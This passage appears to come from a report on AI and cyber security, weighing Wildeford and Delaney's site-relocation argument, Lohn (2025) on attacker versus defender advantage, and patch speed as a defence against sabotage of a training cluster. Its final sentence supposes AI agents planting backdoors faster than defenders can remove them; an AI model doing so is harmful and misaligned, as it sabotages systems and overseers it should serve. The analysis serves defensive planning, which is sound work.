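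Wildeford and Delaney's point about moving to another site is stronger against missiles than against bad software, because a second site that uses the same container image has the same flaw. Their argument would be stronger if the two sites built their software separately and used different chips. A demonstration that one flaw worked at every site would weaken it, as would good evidence that a rival could use the flaw without leaving enough traces to justify retaliation.

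### Does AI help the attacker or the defender more?

In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) says there is no single answer, because attackers and defenders have too many goals. AI lets attackers make more attempts and replace lost access faster, which matters most when any disruption would serve the attacker's goal. Defenders can slow intruders, for example by limiting connections or requiring a person to approve dangerous commands. They can also use several layers of protection, which Lohn considers promising against large numbers of capable attackers.

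Lohn expects AI to make systems harder to attack as long as defenders keep up with newly discovered flaws. So far, volunteer maintainers have fallen behind, while organisations that repair their own code have done much better. He also warns that an unreliable patch can cause the damage it was meant to prevent.

The most useful measurement would be how long the project takes to install a tested repair on the training cluster after a flaw is discovered. If the project could do this faster than a rival could exploit the flaw, sabotage would become harder. It would become easier again if AI agents could plant new backdoors faster than the project could find and remove them.
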